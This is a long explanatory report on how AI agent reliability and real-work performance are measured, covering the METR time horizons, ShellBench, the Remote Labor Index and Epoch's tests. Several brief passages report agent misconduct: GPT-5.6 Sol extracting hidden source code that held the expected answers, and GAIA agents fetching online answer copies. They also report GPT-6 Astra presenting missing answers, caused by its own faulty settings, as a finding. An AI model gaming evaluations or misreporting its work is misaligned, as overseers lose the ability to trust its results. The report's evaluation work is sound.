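The most accurate agent succeeds almost five times as often as the least accurate one, but it is only slightly more consistent and no better at telling its successes from its failures (discrimination). A reviewer who started with the results that had its lowest confidence scores would find errors only a little faster than by checking at random. The highest discrimination score of any agent was 0.75.

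Over the 24 months, calibration and compliance clearly improved. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Surprisingly, most agents coped well with failing tools but less well with reworded requests, though customers can phrase a request in many ways.

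In the airline tasks, the model acting as judge checked for four kinds of violation: making unauthorised changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify the customer's identity, and letting the customer talk the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall, and severe violations were rare.

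The study's main claim is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. This narrow range depends partly on how the researchers built the score. Robustness was already close to its maximum for most agents, so a third of the score had little room to rise. The predictability component is the Brier score, which tends to rise with accuracy and equals it for an agent that always claims to be certain. The separate results for consistency and discrimination are therefore stronger evidence than the overall figure.

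The sample is also small. With 26 airline tasks, the margin of error on a success rate of 80% can be as large as 15 percentage points, and running each task five times doesn't add new kinds of task. The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have produced a different pattern. The violation counts depend on a language model's judgement. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file in their working folder or in copies online, and many went straight to an online copy. Princeton closed these routes for the final version.

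In late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no data on whether later models are more consistent.

### Reworded requests and failing tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repetition, rewording and tool faults in one test. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state of each. Light rewording replaces words with synonyms or reorders the request, while stronger rewording adds irrelevant details or has the user correct themselves partway through. The tool faults include timeouts, refused requests and incomplete data.

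Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original wording and 141 of 160 with the stronger changes. Their failure rate rose from about 3% to 12%, even though the task hadn't changed. Tool faults had a similar effect. When tools began to fail, the success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points for a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, and by 10 points for one that also wrote reflections on its mistakes. The simple agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered, and the reflective one from 35 of 52.

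These results cover two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 fairly easy tasks with two runs per setting. The comparison between the two designs, in particular, could easily change with another set of tasks. Gupta also says that single-run success overestimates reliability by 20–40%, but the breakdown by type of task shows a smaller gap. The largest gap is in travel and online shopping, where 87.5% of single runs succeeded and both runs succeeded in 75% of pairs, an overestimate of about 17%.

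### Newer models on everyday tasks

The largest of these tests, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), covers models from the autumn of 2026. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. A typical task comes with nearly 200 files, some out of date or contradictory. The agent might have to choose a restaurant that suits everyone, or work out which freight charges are due. Each task has criteria for correctness and for safety, such as not exposing private details or not recommending a duplicate payment. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

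The first edition, in November, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The December edition has 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The researchers ran nearly every model in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. These are the five models with the highest averages:

| Model | Average success | All three attempts succeed (pass^3) | Attempts that failed a safety criterion |
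|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| All 19 models | 42.9% | 26.5% | 17.1% |

The ranking depends on the measure. GPT-6.1 Sol has a higher average than GPT-6.2 Astra but completes all three attempts slightly less often. Gemini 4 Carbon almost matches GPT-6.2 Astra on average but fails a safety criterion about twice as often. Some of those failures may be attempts that produced no usable work, and leaving out attempts that failed every criterion lowers Gemini 4 Carbon's safety failure rate to 15.8%.

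Across all models, at least one of the three attempts succeeded in 59.9% of cases, and all three succeeded in 26.5%. So in about a third of cases, the same agent, with the same settings, both passed and failed the same task. Other tests show similar variation. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the best of four runs beat the average of the four for all 76 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

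This variation makes a single run a poor test for rare damage. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of five, a single test run misses the problem 80% of the time, and five runs miss it 33% of the time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) makes this argument against one-off audits. It also criticises a benchmark for averaging the results of its repeated runs, which hid differences that an auditor needs to see.

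Koc and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 55.4% to 65.3% depending on the scaffold. Among the five best models, the choice of scaffold typically made about as much difference as the choice of model.

The low pass rates partly reflect strict grading. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In 518 attempts, the agent's only fault was that it didn't name all the files that supported its choice. Those attempts were probably good enough for someone choosing a restaurant, but missing sources would matter more to an accountant who needs to trace a payment.

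The safety figures are also uncertain because they count unmet criteria, not actual harm. In the tasks chosen for publication, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required them to plan around a child's school pickup, and an agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. In another task, 40% of attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or charges from the wrong month. No money was paid, but an agent with permission to make payments might have acted on the same mistake.

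GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with it 90% of the time. On safety, they confirmed only 10 of its 17 fails and rejected 3 of its 84 passes. A typical task has about four safety criteria, so even a small share of wrong passes could hide many unsafe attempts. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than 17.1%. Inconsistent grading may also make the agents look less consistent than they are.

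### Whether high accuracy would be enough

Separate tests of reliability may become unnecessary if agents become accurate enough, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. By the Princeton formula, an agent with an average success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², so an agent with 99% accuracy scores at least 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this argument holds when accuracy is perfect, but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tests. They expect the gap to last because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. That second point is weak, because a shop only needs an agent that can handle its refunds, even if the agent would fail the hardest new benchmark. Success on a fixed set of tasks can rise quickly, as it did on the older τ-bench tasks.

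In their summary of the study, Rabanser and colleagues say they don't think people could tolerate a 1% error rate if the errors were completely unpredictable. That rate falls short of the three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999% reliability) they want for autonomous, high-stakes work, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They acknowledge that a straight line through their early reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they reject that forecast because they don't expect the later nines to be any easier to reach than the first.

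These benchmarks are too small to settle the disagreement. They have between 20 and about 200 tasks each, and showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. They do show that the best current agents are far below 99.9% on tasks this difficult. In ShellBench, the best combination of model, scaffold and effort level succeeded 70% of the time.

Accuracy would also have to cover more than the final result. Among the ShellBench attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion. An agent that completes every refund correctly but exposes another customer's details in one case in nine would score 100% on a test that checks only the refunds.

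## Tests that measure how long a task an agent can finish

A success rate depends on how hard the test's tasks are, so GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench does little to predict how well it would do on a firm's own work. METR, the research organisation whose results Ord analysed, uses a more familiar measure, the time a skilled person would take to do the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

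METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes this less to missing skills than to trouble stringing together long sequences of actions.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

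### METR's method

For most of 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to up to 30 hours. An agent might have to look up a fact, write a function or train a classifier. A program scores the result.

METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the agent. It records a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

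The agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. METR searches the runs for cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the scores of suspicious ones.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

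Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals a quarter.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

For OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), for example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.81. The formula then gives nine minutes at 90%, about half a minute at 99%, and less than two seconds at 99.9%. A constant failure rate per minute, as in Ord's half-life model, would instead give about two minutes at 99%. Both 99% figures are extrapolations, and they differ fourfold only because they use different curves.

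METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. Faulty tasks would also matter much more, because a perfect agent scores only 99% if one task in 100 has a wrong answer key. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates.

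Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, shows how fragile the extrapolation is. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour. By the same formula, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, shorter than GPT-5's, even though Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is five times as long. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the whole curve.

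METR then altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The curve became much steeper, so its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though the altered results were strictly better. With these values, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, roughly ten times the earlier figure. The 99% horizon therefore depends largely on a handful of failures on easy tasks, which could be real lapses or faults in the tasks.

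METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures even on trivial tasks. It chose that ceiling as a rough figure, inspired by research on human error. This curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard one. If it is right, no task is short enough for an agent to complete it 99.9% of the time. METR's data therefore can't show whether a 99.9% horizon exists.

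### How horizons have grown

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from METR's Ajeya Cotra, who reports the interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
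| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is more than an hour longer in this table than in the original measurement, mainly because METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. The first four rows predate that correction.

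The intervals widen down the table because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. That month, METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

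*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is presumably a 50% horizon, since METR uses 50% for its headline figures. If it is 40 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about seven hours with GPT-5's slope and about four hours with Opus 4.6's. At 99%, the horizons are about nine minutes and about one minute, respectively.

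The length of task that leading models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025. Using its January 2026 task suite, it estimated 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024, so the measured pace depends on both the period and the tasks.

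### Work that needs judgment

The November update included a few tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

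Models are improving at this work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time.

The gap probably has to do with training. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check success immediately, as with code and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the outcome may take months to appear. In its June tests, METR saw a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5, which solved software tasks that no earlier public model had solved but chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

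Many high-stakes decisions also can't be checked quickly. A lender may not learn for years whether it should have refused a loan, so time horizons measured on software tasks are probably a poor guide to how well an agent would make that decision.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, then checked how well the resulting curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fit. Their curves did better than METR's on all 12 measures.

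They found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of their estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. They didn't dispute the exponential growth.

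Models with horizons of a few minutes are old, but the flat stretch still matters for anyone who wants high reliability. On these data, a two-minute task is about as hard as a 30-minute one, whereas METR's curve implies that an agent will be noticeably more reliable on the shorter task. A firm that gives its agent only short tasks as a precaution may therefore gain less than it expects. The GPT-5 extrapolation from 25 minutes down to half a minute covers almost all of this stretch.

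The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, accounted for this uncertainty and found that the confidence intervals widened by 14%. If METR's times were all too high or too low by the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could really be about four hours or 23 hours.

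METR's average times also leave out people who failed, which makes tasks that many people fail look easier than they are. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. METR had identified an error in the opposite direction, since the longest recorded times in noisy data are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out no change or a reduction of up to 60%.

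The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate. No one has tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the growth rate would also be wrong.

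METR accepts that many reasonable changes to its method would lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and that using a different curve could alone lower them by up to 35%. But it says the results mostly stay within its confidence intervals, which are very wide, and that the choice of tasks matters more. When it left out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of that drop came from removing a few research-engineering tasks on which the model had done especially well.

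These replies are more convincing for the trend than for any single horizon. A firm can reasonably conclude that agents now finish much longer software tasks than they did a year ago, but the difference between a 10-hour and a 14-hour horizon isn't a good reason to choose one agent over another.

### Tasks cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Much office work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten rules and other people's cooperation. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. They also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it, since code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use.

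The gap may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal records and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

Outside software, how long a task takes a human may not predict well whether an agent will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relationship, one on understanding videos and the other on a wide range of economically useful tasks. METR replies that it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differ. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so agents could have a horizon of a week in software but only minutes in another occupation.

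METR also advises against reading an eight-hour horizon as a day of an experienced employee's work, because the people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Suppose an accountant can correct a client's ledger in ten minutes because she has kept it for years, while a competent newcomer would need two hours. The length to compare with an agent's horizon is closer to two hours, unless the firm can give the agent what the accountant knows.

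### Using a horizon for a high-stakes task

The time a person needs to finish a task measures its difficulty, but an easy task can still be dangerous. An irreversible bank transfer may take a clerk only two minutes. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so an agent that stops and reports that it can't finish gets the same score as one that deletes a database.

A long horizon also doesn't guarantee that an agent will get many small tasks right in a row. A thousand refunds at two minutes each add up to 33 hours of work, but METR would count them as a two-minute task done a thousand times. If the agent gets 99% of them right, about ten will be wrong, even if its horizon is a week.

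An agent's success rate can differ widely between tasks of the same length, which the average doesn't show. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A firm can often find out which group its task belongs to by running the agent on it a few times. That can be enough to rule the agent out, but not to show that it is right 99.9% of the time.

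Horizons are most useful where somebody can easily check the result before it takes effect. If automatic tests catch every faulty version of a program, an agent that succeeds half the time on week-long projects is valuable, since a failure only wastes computing time and delays the result. Without such a check, the 50% horizon is the wrong figure to use for planning.

The growth rate gives a rough idea of how long higher reliability might take. In METR's formula, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by a fixed factor, about 17 with GPT-5's slope and about 50 with Opus 4.6's. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would need 15 to 20 months to gain one more nine on tasks of the same length. An agent that now completes a given kind of task 99% of the time would reach 99.9% between about March and August 2028. This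 assumes that the trend continues, that the formula holds well beyond the data, and that no ceiling keeps the success rate below 99.9%, for example at 99.5%.

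## Professional work graded against a human standard

A time horizon shows how difficult a task an agent can finish, but an employer also needs to know whether the result is good enough to use. Several tests now measure this directly. They give an agent the instructions and files from work that clients have paid for, or from a close imitation of it, and judge the result by what a client or employer would accept. These tests followed OpenAI's GDPval (2025), in which experts compared AI output with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations.

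### Criteria met and jobs accepted

A grader can give work partial credit using a list of criteria (a rubric), or accept or reject it as a whole. Suppose an agent prepares ten tax returns, and each fails one of the rubric's ten criteria, for example by omitting a bank account or claiming a deduction twice. The agent has met 90% of the criteria but completed none of the jobs, because the client can't file any of the returns without corrections. An agent that prepared nine perfect returns and failed every criterion on the tenth would also score 90% on the rubric, but nine of its returns would be ready to file.

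The gap can widen as the list of criteria gets longer, just as small error rates per step add up over a long task. An agent that independently meets each criterion 90% of the time meets all of them on only 2% of jobs with 36 criteria.

Some tests deal with this by setting a high pass mark. *DAYJOB*, from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, has agents complete 50 professional tax assignments, including partnerships, estates and international returns, using 1,789 client files. An attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the rubric's points. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8%. A passing attempt can still contain a mistake that matters, such as an omitted bank account, if the mistake loses no more than 5% of the points.

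A rubric can also be too strict. For example, ShellBench failed agents that chose the right restaurant but didn't name every file behind the choice. A rubric can also leave out what a client cares about most. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried rubrics first and found that some work, especially design, could meet every criterion and still fall below a professional standard, so they had people judge the whole job instead.

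### The Remote Labor Index

The index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. They bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, and ended up with 240 projects. Typical projects include an animated advertisement, a set of architectural drawings and a 3D model of a product. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

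Three graders compare the agent's work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if most of them decide that the agent met the brief at least as well as the professional did and that a reasonable client would accept the result.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were mostly small jobs, worth $1,720 in total, compared with about $144,000 for all 240. Many of the failures were basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Agents did better at separating vocals from music, making sound effects and logos, writing reports, and coding interactive charts.

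The best score rose to 4.2% by February 2026. The next update came in July (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*), when Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

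Part of the rise came from giving agents more time, software and feedback. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5) ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even though it already had a longer time limit and more software, so better models probably account for most of the later rise.

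People still have to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human graders on older models. On newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and operating such software is one of the things agents do worst, though they are improving. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

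Human grading also gets harder as agents improve. In 2025 the graders agreed 94% of the time, but almost every project failed, and two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. The 41.3% figure therefore depends more on the graders' judgement than the 2.5% figure did.

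An acceptance rate of 41.3% is too low for most unattended work. By the break-even formula, sending everything straight to the client is worthwhile only if a rejected job loses less than about 70% of what an accepted one gains. With a reviewer, the same agent could be very useful, because the graders took 11 minutes on average to judge work that typically takes a professional more than a day. Review would probably take longer at an ordinary firm, because the graders had the professional's version for comparison and much of the work they saw in 2025 was obviously bad. A client with only the brief would also miss more problems.

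The standard for each project is one finished piece of work that an experienced freelancer chose to sell as a sample. Another freelancer with the same brief wouldn't match it every time, so 41.3% shouldn't be compared with a human score of 100%. A firm would need the human failure rate to tell whether switching to an agent increases its errors, and the index doesn't measure it.

### Epoch's own work

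Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a similar test using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

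In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% on the rubric. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would still have rejected every result, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the agents may have met the easier criteria.

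Agents did best on coding, data analysis and other clearly defined work. They did worse when they had to infer a standard from examples or decide what was worth doing. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's house style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments.

GPT-6 Astra made its most worrying error in a pilot experiment it ran on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. This error is harder for a manager to notice than a cluttered chart, because discovering that the finding was false would require checking the experiment's settings.

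Epoch repeated the test in November. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

These results partly reflect Epoch's choice of tasks. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If tasks are dropped once agents can do them, the test will keep showing failures. Eleven tasks is also a small sample. An agent that could do almost a quarter of such tasks acceptably would still have a 5% chance of failing all 11.

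### JobBench and Agents' Last Exam

Other tests cover more occupations by replacing human graders with a model or a program. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, based on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated their duties by how much they wanted AI to take them over. Reporters, for example, most wanted help checking facts against source material. In the corresponding task, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with official limits, identifies the communities at greatest risk and assembles the material for a story.

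The scoring is stricter than an ordinary rubric. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, which Li and colleagues group into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. The score for a task is

Σ w_r z_r / Σ w_r,

where w_r is the weight of chain r, and z_r is 1 if the agent meets every criterion in the chain and 0 otherwise. An agent that reaches the right number by a faulty method gets nothing for that chain. It can still get credit for other chains in the same task, so the score remains a measure of partial progress and not of finished jobs.

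Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in the May 2026 study, scoring 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 42.7%, and no model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI exceeded 19%. Opus 4.7 did best in arts and media (64.2%), a category that includes reporters, and worst in management (38.8%) and computing and mathematics (39.2%).

Li and colleagues kept a task only if trial runs by several agents together covered more than 90% of its rubric. In the final set, 95.4% of the requirements were met by at least one run, but no single agent could reliably complete whole tasks. The filter removed work that no agent could do, so the scores are higher than they would be on a representative sample of the work people want to give agents.

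A small model, Grok 4.1 Fast, did the grading for less than $2 per full run. Its scores were within 0.7% of those from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the cheaper judge could replace the expensive one. This comparison doesn't show whether either model's grades would match those of an accountant or an editor. The risk of a mismatch is probably smaller than on the Remote Labor Index, because most of the criteria concern specific numbers and facts.

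*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers 55 occupations and scores the results with code, without any judgement by a model. A program applies the same standard every time and costs little to run again, so it suits repeated testing. But someone has to specify in advance what a correct result looks like, which is easier for a spreadsheet total than for advice to a client.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

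FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, scores agents on whether the person responsible for a software project would merge their changes into the main code. This maintainer may refuse a change that works, for instance because it is hard to read or duplicates something the project already has. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison.

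Results on private company code are similar. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from codebases that are licensed from companies and not available online. The tasks include billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems, where a bad change could affect every customer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate in September, at 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a general success rate, even with 640 runs across eight agents.

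These tests imitate code review, which is already part of software work. When an agent's work is acceptable half the time, the main harm is lost time for the maintainer if the maintainer reads every change before merging it, but if a company lets the agent merge its own changes, the unacceptable ones go into the product.

### Why the scores differ

| Test | Kind of work | What the score counts | Best score |
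|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Whole jobs a client would accept | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A research group's own tasks | Share of the rubric | 65% (October 2026) |
| JobBench, harder half | Duties workers want to delegate | Share of reasoning chains, by weight | 45.9% (May 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software | Whether a maintainer would merge the work | 49.1% (November 2026) |
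| DAYJOB: Tax | Professional tax assignments | Attempts that earn 95% of the rubric | 10.8% |

The scores differ partly because the grading rules differ. Epoch's 65% is the highest score in the table, but none of the jobs behind it was acceptable, while the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index represents about 99 finished projects.

The choice of work matters at least as much. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both had experts compare the agent's work with a human's, but in February 2026 the best agents matched or beat the professional on 74% of GDPval's tasks and 4% of the index's projects. GDPval's tasks were mostly research and writing, and came with exactly the information required. The Remote Labor Index projects required videos, 3D models and other work in software that agents handled badly.

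Agents tend to do best when the work is mainly text or code, the instructions are complete and the result is easy to check. They do worse when they have to check their own work by looking or listening, use specialised graphical software, or work out what the client really needs. Exceptions are common, so a broad job title is a poor guide to how well an agent will do. For example, computing was one of Opus 4.7's weaker categories on JobBench, and in 2025 agents could make logos but failed at most other design work.

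The Center for AI Safety found that, unlike on METR's software tasks, agents' success on the index did not fall as the time a person would need increased. Current models can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

The ranking of models also changes from test to test. GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's tasks but passed half as many tax assignments. A firm that chose an agent based on one of these tests could easily pick the wrong one for its own work.

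These scores may soon be out of date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) shows that the best score on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, rose from 30% in February 2026 to 49.6% in June. JobBench's 45.9% predates several generations of models, and current ones would probably score well above it. A failure on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that agents will still fail at the same work a year later.

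### What the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham describe the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents as sets of isolated tasks. The agent receives one fixed request, works alone and hands in one result, without being able to ask the client for clarification. The tasks also omit or don't require most of the company knowledge an employee would need. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects to make the workspace messier, and Epoch provides a new hire's context, but neither reproduces years of working with the same people.

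The index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with a client or a team, which makes some work look easier than it is. It can also make agents look worse than they are, because freelancers often send a draft and revise it after comments. Some of the rejected projects might have been acceptable after one round of feedback.

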